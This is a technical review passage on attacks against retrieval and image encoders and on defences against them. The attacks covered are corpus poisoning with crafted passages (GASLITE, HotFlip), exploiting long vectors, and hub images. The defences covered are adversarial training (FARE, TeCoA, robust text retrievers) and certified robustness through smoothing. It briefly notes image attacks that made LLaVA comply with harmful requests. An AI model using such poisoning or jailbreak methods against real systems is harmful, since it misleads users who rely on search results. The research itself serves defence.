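Some of the benefit of training with labels may come from familiarity with the test queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that encoders are easier to fool on queries unlike those in their training data. Contriever trained on no search queries, while Contriever-ms trained on MS MARCO, the source of the queries in the GASLITE tests. On Natural Questions, which Contriever-ms did not train on, 100 GASLITE passages reached 73.1% of queries, compared with 53.9% on MS MARCO. This is weak support because the rate also rose for the three other encoders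 tested on both collections, and the Natural Questions corpus is less than a third the size of MS MARCO's.

Contriever is also the only label-free model among the nine encoders in the main GASLITE experiments. The other eight had some form of paired supervision, yet the success rate of one passage on a single topic ranged from 5.0% to 99.2% across them. We therefore can't tell much about how easily an encoder can be fooled from the fact that it was trained on labels.

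### Long vectors

A dot-product score depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, so a long vector can outrank one that points closer to the query. Suppose the query is at (0.8, 0.6), an ordinary passage is at (1, 0), and a crafted passage is at (3, −1). The ordinary passage scores 0.8 and the crafted one scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the crafted passage ranks first. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The query and the ordinary passage have length 1, so the ordinary passage still scores 0.8. The crafted passage has length √10, so its score falls to 0.57 and it ranks second.

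A longer crafted vector helps the attacker only if it points at least roughly towards the query. For a query at (−0.6, 0.8), the same crafted passage scores −2.6, and lengthening its vector would lower the score further. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that a sufficiently long vector could be retrieved for any query. This requires every query to have a positive cosine with that vector, which is easier to arrange when the queries are concentrated in one part of the space.

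One of their examples shows how much vector length matters on Contriever-ms. The query about Hopalong Cassidy's horse has a dot product of 2.36 with itself, so its vector has a length of √2.36, or about 1.54. The passage with the right answer scores 1.97 against the query. The crafted passage scores 4.29, which is higher than the query's score against itself and would be impossible with cosine similarity. To score that high, the crafted passage's vector must have a length of at least 4.29/1.54, or about 2.8, while the longest ordinary passages have a length of about 2.

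Zhong and colleagues tested what happens to label-free Contriever when the system shortens every passage vector that exceeds a limit α:

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p)=E(p)\,\frac{\min(\lVert E(p)\rVert,\alpha)}{\lVert E(p)\rVert}$$

The paper's printed formula inverts the fraction, which would make long vectors even longer, but its description and results fit the version above. With 50 crafted passages and no limit, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of Natural Questions queries. A limit of 2.25 reduced this to 7.2%, a limit of 1.75 to 0.6%, and cosine similarity to 0.0%. Ordinary top-20 accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4% with the limit of 1.75, and to 49.8% with cosine similarity.

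In this experiment, the encoder kept the same weights, trained without labels, and only the scoring changed. The crafted passages therefore depended on length, and missing labels alone cannot explain Contriever's extreme weakness. The experiment does not show that a limit on length would stop an informed attacker, because Zhong and colleagues report no attack designed to work within that limit.

Ben-Tov and Sharif designed an attack on Contriever-ms for a system that rejects any passage whose vector is longer than the longest ordinary one. They added a length penalty to GASLITE. Ten passages aimed at one topic then reached the top 10 for 9.6% of queries, compared with 99.9% without the filter. They expect better tuning to raise the 9.6%, but it is well below the 26.5% that unrestricted GASLITE achieved on the most robust of the nine encoders. Contriever-ms therefore does not look unusually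 weak when the attacker can't use extra-long vectors.

### Why dot-product scoring is not the whole explanation

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that encoders using the dot product are more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. The two Contriever models account for much of that pattern. With one passage aimed at a single topic, the attack succeeded less often on two other dot-product encoders (29.2% on ANCE and 24.7% on the dot-product version of MPNet) than on two cosine encoders (51.4% on Arctic and 42.6% on E5). DPR also uses the dot product, and a single HotFlip passage fooled it on at most 0.1% of queries.

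The two versions of MPNet offer a somewhat closer comparison because they started from the same pretrained network. The cosine version had a rate of 5.0%, about a fifth of the dot-product version's. But they also differ in their later training and in how they turn token vectors into an embedding, so the scoring formula may not explain the whole difference.

Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why attackers can produce very long vectors on Contriever but not on the dot-product MPNet. A likely reason is how each encoder combines its tokens. BERT-type networks end with a step that rescales each token's vector to a roughly fixed length. DPR, ANCE and the dot-product MPNet build the embedding from the vector of one special token at the start of the text, so the embedding's length can't vary much. ANCE then rescales the embedding once more.

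Contriever instead averages the vectors of all the tokens. The average of 50 vectors of length 1 has a length of 1/√50, or 0.14, if they are all at right angles to one another, and a length of 1 if they all point the same way. In this example, an attacker who finds tokens with similar output vectors could therefore make the embedding up to seven times as long. Contriever-ms also averages its token vectors and uses the dot product, which would explain why training on labels did not remove the weakness.

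### Crowded embeddings

Cosine similarity removes the advantage of longer vectors, but cosine encoders still differ widely in how easily they are fooled. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect the cause is anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow part of the space, which gives even unrelated texts a cosine similarity well above zero. The next table gives the average similarity between a search query and an unrelated offensive statement, and the success rate of one GASLITE passage aimed at a single topic.

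| Cosine encoder | Similarity of unrelated text | Success rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 42.6% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 17.0% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 51.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 12.4% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 0.001 | 5.0% |

Apart from Arctic, the more crowded encoders were easier to fool. A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and all of them share one common direction, so that two unrelated texts have an average cosine of c. A planted passage that points exactly along the common direction scores √c with every query. An ordinary passage scores c + (1 − c)ρ, where ρ is the cosine between the parts of the query and the passage that they don't share with everything else. The planted passage wins if

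$$\rho<\frac{\sqrt c}{1+\sqrt c}$$

With c = 0.7, the planted passage outscores every passage whose specific match ρ is below 0.46, but with c = 0.02 it outscores only those below 0.12. Crowding raises the scores of ordinary passages too, but it raises the planted passage's score more.

The same model shows why one planted passage is rarely enough for arbitrary queries. In E5, the correct passage for the Hopalong Cassidy query scores 0.905. If c is about 0.69, that passage's ρ is about 0.7, and a passage at the common centre would rank below it. This fits the GASLITE results, where on most encoders a single passage aimed at arbitrary queries reached the top 10 for almost none of them. Queries on one topic share an additional direction, which gives the attacker a better target.

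Arctic may be an exception because the table compares queries with statements. The attacker benefits most when queries are closer to one another than to the passages that answer them, as captions in CLIP are closer to one another than to photographs. Arctic's queries may well be arranged this way, since passages placed exactly at the centres of its query clusters would have reached 81.1% of arbitrary queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that anisotropy correlates with vulnerability, but leave it to later work to test whether one causes the other.

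Li and colleagues looked for the same relation in newer encoders. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between 100,000 random pairs of documents and compared it with their HotFlip results for seven encoders, leaving out Contriever-ms because the effect of vector length would have distorted the comparison. On MS MARCO, the linear correlation between crowding and attack success was 0.91. They report no significant correlation between crowding and poisoning on Natural Questions or HotpotQA.

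The 0.91 correlation on MS MARCO is weaker evidence than it appears. Four of the seven encoders had success rates below 1% even with 50 passages, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between those four and the other three. Li and colleagues calculated 36 correlations, and one or two would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. The link between crowding and sensitivity to misspellings is more convincing because it appeared on all three datasets, although it was only borderline significant on HotpotQA.

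The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model was trained further on MS MARCO, with a penalty on similarity between documents, to try to make it more robust by spreading out its document embeddings. On a collection of financial posts, the average cosine similarity between documents fell from 0.801 to 0.139, with no loss of search quality. However, the retrained model was not consistently better at handling misspelled, reordered or reworded queries.

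Li and colleagues conclude that crowding is more useful as a warning sign than as something to train against. One experiment reasonably supports this for altered queries. But they did not attack the retrained encoder with crafted passages, where crowding should matter most. In the simple model above, retraining would lower the threshold for ρ from 0.47 to 0.27 and make a universal passage considerably harder to build. Running the existing HotFlip attack on the original and retrained encoders would show whether this happens in practice.

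### Label-free image encoders

Braakman's 2025 thesis, which revived the retrieval defence, includes a comparison close to the one proposed in 2018. It tested the same retrieval classifier with DINOv2, which was trained without labels, and with ResNet-50, an older network trained on labelled images. Under PGD, the gradient-based attack, accuracy was 61.1% with DINOv2 and 31.5% with ResNet-50. Under the Square attack, which uses random search, accuracy was 28.0% with DINOv2 and 27.2% with ResNet-50.

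The gradient masking described earlier probably explains why the PGD figures appear to support the 2018 proposal so strongly. With DINOv2, accuracy was 33 percentage points higher under PGD than under Square, compared with only about four points higher with ResNet-50. The retrieval step seems to hide the gradient much more effectively with DINOv2, perhaps because the similarities of the nearest stored images are further apart.

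The Square results are more informative, and the two encoders differ by only 0.8 percentage points. With 250 test images, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The test could also have missed a moderate advantage for either encoder.

Even a reliable difference in robustness between DINOv2 and ResNet-50 would not show the effect of labels, because the models also differ in size and training data. A controlled comparison would train the same network on the same images with and without labels, then attack the similarity between embeddings directly. Without such a comparison, the best evidence is that label-free image encoders fail badly when attacked. DINOv2 with a small classifier and no retrieval had 0.0% accuracy under PGD on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The next section covers adding attacked images to label-free training.

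### Features that nobody trained

Zhao and Cho suggested searching by raw pixels instead of learned features. They expected this to be extremely robust to changes too small for people to notice, but less accurate on ordinary images. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel if the dog has moved or the light has changed.

Their expectation about robustness is only partly right. Let a and b be stored images from different classes, with a closer to the input x. The attacker adds a change δ of at most ε per pixel value to make b closer. The change alters the difference between the two squared distances by

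$$2\,\delta\cdot(b-a)\le 2\varepsilon\sum_i|b_i-a_i|$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a and b differ by 0.2 per value on average. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can close a gap of up to 2 × 0.031 × 0.2, or about 0.0125, in the mean squared difference. If the input's mean squared difference is 0.030 from a and 0.040 from b, the gap is 0.010, so a budget of 8/255 is enough to change the nearest neighbour but 4/255 is not. Comparing raw pixels prevents the network from amplifying small changes, but it doesn't protect an input that lies almost equally close to two classes.

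Comparing raw pixels also gives little protection against planted images. If pixel values vary around their average with a variance of σ², two unrelated images have a mean squared difference of about 2σ², while an image made of the average values differs from each of them by only about σ². An attacker could plant this average image without computing any gradient, and for a typical query it would rank above every unrelated photograph and below only fairly close matches.

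For text, BM25 is the obvious alternative. It compares words directly and has no embedding for an attacker to move. For a passage of average length, with the main setting used by Li and colleagues, its score is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{f_t}{f_t+0.9}$$

where f_t counts how often the query word t appears in the passage, and idf(t) is larger for rarer words. A word that appears once contributes 0.53 times its idf, and one that appears 50 times contributes 0.98 times. Repetition therefore less than doubles a word's contribution, and words that are not in the query contribute nothing.

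Zhong and colleagues may have failed to fool BM25 partly because their optimiser was weak. BM25 would score a mixture of common question words higher on average than their passage, which repeated "what" 50 times. A better attack would probably still struggle with arbitrary questions, because a short passage can hold only a few of the rare words that thousands of different questions contain.

An attacker who knows the query has a much easier task, because a copy of the query contains all of its words and a passage that answers it often lacks some. Sung and colleagues cut BM25's nDCG@10 by more than half by planting copied scientific claims.

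BM25 also finds fewer of the right documents on most collections. In tests by Li and colleagues, its average nDCG@10 over 13 BEIR datasets was 42.0 out of 100, compared with 47.3 for Contriever-ms and 64.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. BM25 did beat the best encoder on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, by 44.4 to 35.7. For most other uses, replacing a modern encoder with BM25 to stop crafted passages would make retrieval much worse, though BM25 may still be useful as a second check.

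## Does adversarial training harden an encoder, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training makes image encoders much harder to fool with small changes to a picture. FARE, a method that needs no labels, raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from zero to 32% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 12 percentage points. Text retrievers have gained much less. In a broad 2026 test, adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks that insert sentences by two thirds, but an attacker who could swap as many words as needed still moved an irrelevant passage to first place every time.

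### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the most damaging version of each image within the perturbation budget ε:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training approximates the attacker's inner maximization by running a few steps of PGD on each image, because finding the exact maximum would take too long. It then updates the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images, which is a step in the defender's outer minimization.

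Adversarial training of a classifier can use the original label as its target, because the attack doesn't change the right answer. An encoder outputs a vector, and no dataset lists the correct vector for each image. Training the encoder only to give the altered and clean images the same embedding isn't enough, because it could do this perfectly by mapping every image to a single point.

### How FARE works

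Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, solve this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and using its embedding of the clean image as the target:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)=\max_{|z-x|\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained and z is any image within the budget. Since z can be the clean image itself, a low loss also keeps the clean embedding close to where it was. In the two-item example from the start of this report, the query's embedding had to move by about 0.14 before the wrong item ranked first. If the FARE loss for that query were below 0.02, which is 0.14 squared, no change within the budget could alter the result.

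FARE takes its training target from the original encoder, so it needs neither labels nor captions. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a large CLIP model on ImageNet images without their labels for two epochs, with ten PGD steps per image. They trained one version with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the similarity between an image x and a text t, whose embedding is ψ(t). If φ_FT is the encoder after training, then

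$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert,\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\rVert\big)}$$

If an embedding barely changes, its similarity to every text therefore stays nearly the same, including texts not used in training. The factor of 2 accounts for changes in both the embedding's length and its direction.

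The theorem limits how much similarities can change, but it does not prove robustness, and its bound loosens as the distance on the right-hand side grows. On clean images, embeddings from the version trained at 4/255 had an average squared distance of 47.6 from the original embeddings, or a typical distance of about 6.9. At that distance, the theorem limits the change in cosine to 0.1 only for embeddings with a length of 138 or more. The measured accuracies are probably a better guide than this bound.

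### Keeping the reader and the index

The same measurements show why FARE can replace CLIP without much other work. An attack with a budget of 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by an average squared distance of 903.8, compared with 81.9 for the FARE encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoder into LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to encode images, and changed nothing else. Without an attack, LLaVA's photo-captioning score fell from 115.5 to 102.4. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 40.9 with the new encoder and 3.1 with the original.

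A stored index should also remain usable after the switch to a hardened encoder. FARE doesn't change CLIP's text encoder, so text embeddings stay exactly the same, and old image embeddings should remain roughly comparable with new ones. But Schlarmann and colleagues did not test the new encoder with an old image index, so an operator would have to check how many relevant images a search still finds. Switching encoders also doesn't change embeddings that are already stored, so if someone planted an altered image before the switch, the operator has to encode it again to get any protection.

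### The supervised alternative

TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) uses labels to train the image encoder so that even an attacked photo of a dog has a higher cosine similarity to "a photo of a dog" than to the corresponding text for any other ImageNet class.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two disadvantages of TeCoA's loss. It involves only the ImageNet class names, so an image's similarity to any other text can change freely. It also ignores the length of the embedding, which matters for models such as LLaVA. On clean images, TeCoA trained at 4/255 moved the embeddings by an average squared distance of 292.7, about six times as much as FARE. An image index built with the original encoder would therefore be much less likely to work with TeCoA than with FARE.

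The table gives average accuracy on 13 image collections that neither method trained on. The attacks were two strong variants of PGD with 100 steps each.

| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
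| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about seven points more of CLIP's ordinary accuracy than TeCoA at the same training budget, but it is not clearly more robust. Its half-point lead in the last column comes from PCAM, a set of medical images with only two classes. FARE scored 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% with one, which is what an encoder would score by always choosing the same class. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. On ImageNet, where TeCoA had labels to train on, TeCoA reached 44.3% under the 4/255 attack and FARE reached 33.3%.

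Some losses were also much larger than the average. Accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE trained at 4/255, and to 25.4% even at 2/255. An organisation that searches unusual images should measure the loss of accuracy on its own collection before switching.

FARE adds about 0.2% to the computation used in CLIP's original training. It makes two passes over 1.3 million images, with about 11 rounds of computation per image in each pass, for a total of roughly 29 million rounds. CLIP's original training made 32 passes over 400 million images, which is 12.8 billion rounds if each image takes one round per pass.

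### Sim-CLIP and QT-AFT

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replace the squared distance with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and attacked images. Both embeddings come from the encoder in training. To prevent it from mapping everything to one point, the method treats one embedding as a constant while it adjusts the other, then swaps the roles:

$$L=-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(R_p,\mathrm{sg}(R_c)\big)+\cos\big(R_c,\mathrm{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big]$$

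R_c and R_p are the clean and attacked embeddings, and sg marks the one held constant. This loss does not tie the clean embedding to the original encoder's output. LLaVA still worked with the new encoder in the paper's tests, but an image index built with the original encoder is less protected against mismatched embeddings than it would be with FARE.

With training at 4/255, LLaVA's captioning score on clean photographs was 122.3 with Sim-CLIP and 119.4 with FARE. Under attack, the scores were 90.3 and 83.5 at 4/255, and 44.3 and 41.6 at 8/255. Sim-CLIP's lead is modest, and the attack was probably too weak. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE with the same budgets and the same version of LLaVA and measured 40.9 at 4/255, less than half of Hossain and Imteaj's 83.5. It is also unclear whether Sim-CLIP trains without labels. Hossain and Imteaj write that they discarded the labels, but their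 formula for the training attack uses the image's true label.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) introduces QT-AFT, which adds language back into training. A vision-language model first describes each training image in about 50 words. The training loss is FARE's squared distance plus ten times a contrastive loss, which is low when the attacked image matches its own description better than the descriptions of other images. Waseda and colleagues reasoned that attacks usually push an image away from some text, so training should do the same, and that a full description covers more of the image than a class name.

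QT-AFT was trained at 4/255, the same strength used to attack every method. The TeCoA and FARE results on the larger model use the published weights. Averages cover 16 collections for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

| Method | Smaller CLIP: no attack | Smaller CLIP: attack | Larger CLIP: no attack | Larger CLIP: attack | Larger CLIP: attack, without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
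| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | 57.2% | 24.7% | 24.3% |

On the larger model, QT-AFT seems to lose its advantage under attack, again because of PCAM, on which FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack. On the other 11 collections, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points, which is too little to matter much. Its gain in ordinary accuracy is more convincing. When class names replaced the descriptions, the smaller model's accuracy under attack fell from 25.8% to 23.3%, so the detail in the descriptions helped.

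### Image search and label-free encoders

The tests described so far compare images with texts. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compares images with images, which is closer to what an image retriever does. It also applies FARE to DINO, an encoder trained without labels. TeCoA can't be used on DINO because DINO has no text encoder.

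In one test, the encoder had to decide which of two images was more like a third, which the attacker had altered. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. All the hardened encoders had trained only against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The attacks in the last column have a different limit. The squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, can sum to at most 9. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2/255 per value, but the attacker can concentrate the changes in a few places.

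| Encoder | No attack | 4/255 per value | Limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CLIP with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% |

Adversarial training improved agreement with human judgements here, and the protection extended to a kind of change the encoders had not been trained on. Protection doesn't always extend this well. On a larger CLIP model, FARE's accuracy was 65.4% under the first attack but 52.2% under the second.

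The DINO result partly answers the 2018 question about unsupervised extractors. Ordinary label-free training left the encoder defenceless, but adding attacked images to the training, also without labels, made it far more robust. The comparison on CLIP does not suggest that leaving out labels is itself an advantage, since TeCoA, which uses labels, was more robust than the label-free FARE.

Croce and colleagues also used image search to detect pornographic and other unsafe pictures, with an attacker trying to make them pass as safe. Without an attack, all the encoders scored around 90% or more. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training, the FARE version of CLIP kept 75% accuracy, while competing encoders fell below 40%.

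### Beyond the training budget

Protection fades quickly when the attacker can make larger changes. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP model with FARE at 1/255, and its average classification accuracy was 38.0% under attack at 1/255, 20.1% at 2/255 and 2.9% at 4/255. In an apparent exception, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 still helped at 64/255 against attacks meant to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. LLaVA complied with 23 of 40 requests instead of 36. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this attack may overestimate robustness, and the fall in classification accuracy suggests their caution is justified.

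The hub images described earlier used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the larger of the two budgets used to train FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues did not test FARE against hub images. Rerunning the hub attack on the published FARE encoders would be a simple and useful experiment.

An attacker who plants a new image can alter it without limit. Adversarial training can't prevent such an image from reaching a chosen embedding, because an ordinary picture of the right subject would reach it too, but it may change what the planted image looks like. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and altered it until its embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. With the original CLIP the result was meaningless noise, but with the FARE version it was a recognisable picture of the photograph's subject. If this holds generally, an attacker could still plant an image for a given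 search, but people could see what subject it was made to match.

### Training text retrievers

These methods harden only CLIP's image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder as well.

In early work on text retrieval, Lupart and Clinchant trained neural retrievers with FGSM in 2023 to improve search results rather than to resist attacks, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin note in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Li, Lupart and colleagues later ran a small experiment in which they crafted 7,000 documents with their continuous-space attack and used them as wrong answers in further training of the SimLM encoder. Attack success fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would become about 46%. Search quality rose by a negligible 0.002.

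Tamber and colleagues' own study is much larger. They treat retrievers, rerankers (second-stage models that read the query and passage together) and reward models (which grade a language model's answers during its training) as one problem, because each gives a text a score that an attacker may want to raise. For the retriever, they took E5 as it was before its training on labelled pairs, then trained it on such pairs with and without attacks.

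Their main addition to the usual contrastive loss is a penalty for any alteration that raises a passage's score:

$$w\sum_p\max\big(0,\ s(q,p')-s(q,p)\big)^2$$

Here p′ is passage p after a single alteration, and w sets the strength of the penalty. An alteration that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.65 incurs a penalty of 0.0025w, and one that lowers the score incurs none. The alterations were simple edits (typing errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words), HotFlip token swaps, and inserted sentences. For inserted queries, the rule was that an irrelevant passage containing the query must not outscore a relevant one. The experiments also tested PGD on the vectors of the input tokens, and a combination of all these methods.

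The test attacks were much stronger than the training ones. For the swaps and edits, the attacker took an irrelevant passage and changed it for up to 512 steps, testing 256 candidates at each, until it ranked first among 8.8 million passages. The table shows the share of successful attempts, with the average number of steps in brackets. Inserting a sentence succeeds if it raises a relevant passage's score at all, and inserting a query succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place. Search quality is 100 times the average nDCG@10 over 12 collections.

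| Retriever's training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 31.2% | 4.3% | 57.0 |
| Simple edits | 94.8% (161) | 100% (20) | 29.5% | 3.5% | 57.4 |
| HotFlip swaps | 99.7% (66) | 100% (18) | 30.2% | 3.7% | 56.8 |
| PGD | 98.6% (80) | 100% (17) | 28.2% | 4.0% | 58.1 |
| Insertions | 99.3% (64) | 100% (16) | 10.2% | 1.7% | 57.0 |
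| Combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 10.4% | 1.3% | 57.7 |

The HotFlip column matters most for corpus poisoning. After the combined training, an attacker needed 24 swaps instead of 16 and still succeeded every time. The extra swaps would make it harder to alter a genuine passage unnoticed, though they hardly hinder an attacker who plants a nonsense passage and can replace all of it. Training on single changes makes each change less effective, but the attacker can make more of them. Swaps to words that a language model scored as plausible in context also succeeded every time, after 44 steps instead of 34.

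Training against one type of attack also gave little protection against others. Training on insertions did not make the HotFlip attack any harder, and training on HotFlip swaps barely reduced the success of inserted sentences.

Rerankers and reward models improved more than retrievers. Combined training reduced the success rate of inserted sentences against rerankers from 21.1% to 0.3% of passages, although HotFlip still succeeded in 94.5% of cases. Against reward models, HotFlip's success rate fell from 95.3% to 64.7%. Another AI model also slightly preferred answers from language models trained with the hardened reward models, choosing them in about 46% of comparisons and the alternative in 39% to 43%. The attacker's task differed for each kind of model, so these figures don't show that retrievers are inherently harder to protect.

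The same training looks much more effective against a weaker attack. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever strongly trained on simple edits. An attack limited to 64 candidates per step and 128 steps succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% against the version without this training. The full attack succeeded 78.0% and 99.7% of the time, respectively.

### What hardening a text retriever costs

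Average search quality didn't fall in these experiments, and the combined method slightly improved it. On financial posts, where Tamber and Lin's earlier defence had reduced search quality by more than a third, the score fell only from 40.7 to 39.7. Overly strong training can still harm search on individual datasets without lowering the average. With the strongest PGD setting, the average rose slightly to 57.3, but the score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5.

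Combined training took about 20 hours on one H100 processor for the retriever, with roughly 110 million parameters, and about 40 hours on four H100s for the reranker, with 0.6 billion. An operator who hardens a text retriever this way must also re-encode the whole corpus because, unlike FARE, this training does nothing to keep the embeddings of ordinary passages from changing.

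## Can an encoder's robustness be proved?

Researchers can prove that small changes to an image won't alter what a search returns, but only for an averaged version of the encoder. The changes covered by these proofs are much smaller than those in most attacks. The proofs don't cover items that an attacker adds to the corpus, and guarantees for edited text are still limited.

### What a certificate guarantees

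A certificate for retrieval is a proof about one query and one fixed collection. It guarantees that no change to the query smaller than a given distance, called the certified radius, alters which item is nearest. This holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee.

The proof needs two numbers. One is how far the query's embedding has to move before another item becomes the nearest, which was about 0.14 in the earlier two-item example. The other is a limit on how fast the embedding can move as the input changes. An encoder E has a Lipschitz bound L if, for all inputs x and y,

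$$\lVert E(x)-E(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

For images, ‖x − y‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant L is 2, and the nearest item stays the same whenever the embedding moves less than 0.14, the certified radius is 0.14/2, or 0.07. An input change of size 0.05 moves the embedding by at most 0.1, so the nearest item stays the same.

*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) credits this argument to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). The argument also works for longer lists of results. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves that the set of k nearest items stays the same if every distance changes by less than half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th smallest distances. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves a similar result for small changes to stored items.

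It is hard to find a useful Lipschitz constant L, because a tiny change to an image can move an ordinary deep network's embedding a long way. Some networks limit this movement by design, but they are hard to train.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the encoder h with its average over random noise:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In practice, the system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, encodes the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and averages the embeddings. Two nearly identical images produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average embeddings must be close, however erratic h is.

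Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved a limit for encoders whose embeddings all have length 1:

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma}$$

To see where this comes from, let the image change in the direction of a unit vector v, and measure how fast the embedding moves along a unit vector u. Differentiating the average gives a speed of

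$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot h(x+z))\,(v\cdot z)\big]\le\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|v\cdot z|$$

The inequality holds because h has length 1, so u · h lies between −1 and 1. The product v · z is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² gives L. L does not depend on the number of pixels because only the noise along v matters.

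With σ at 0.5, L is about 1.6. If the smoothed query embedding were at the same point as in the two-item example, the certified radius would be 0.14/1.6, or about 0.09.

Pautov and colleagues used the bound for few-shot classification, where a system compares an image's embedding with a prototype for each class, the average embedding of a few labelled examples. If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ the second nearest, the embedding can move by

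$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert c_2-g(x)\rVert^2-\lVert c_1-g(x)\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert c_2-c_1\rVert}$$

before the answer changes, and the certified radius is γ/L. The paper prints the denominator with a square, apparently by mistake. For the two-item example, the formula above gives the correct 0.14 and the printed one gives 0.10. The same square appears in the paper's algorithm. If the code has it too, the certified radii are too large wherever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart.

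### RetrievalGuard

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) applied smoothing to image search. It guarantees that the nearest image will still have the right label, even if a different image becomes the nearest. To get a guarantee for one particular item, an operator could treat every item as its own class.

The margin d is the distance from the query to the nearest item of any other class, minus the distance to the nearest item of its own class. Both distances use smoothed embeddings. If the query's embedding moves by some amount, each distance changes by at most that amount, so the result stays correct if it moves by less than d/2.

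Wu and colleagues then limit the movement. Let F be the greatest length that the original encoder's embeddings can have, which is 1 if the encoder rescales them to length 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Then

$$\lVert g(x)-g(y)\rVert\le 2F\Big(2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to d/2 and solving for the size of the change gives the certified radius:

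$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac{d}{8F}\Big)$$

With σ = 0.5, F = 1 and d = 0.8, the bracket is 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, and the radius is about 0.25. Dividing d/2 by the simpler bound L also gives about 0.25. Wu and colleagues prefer their formula because the simpler bound is much looser for large changes, but their formula increases the radius by at most about 8% because d cannot exceed 2F.

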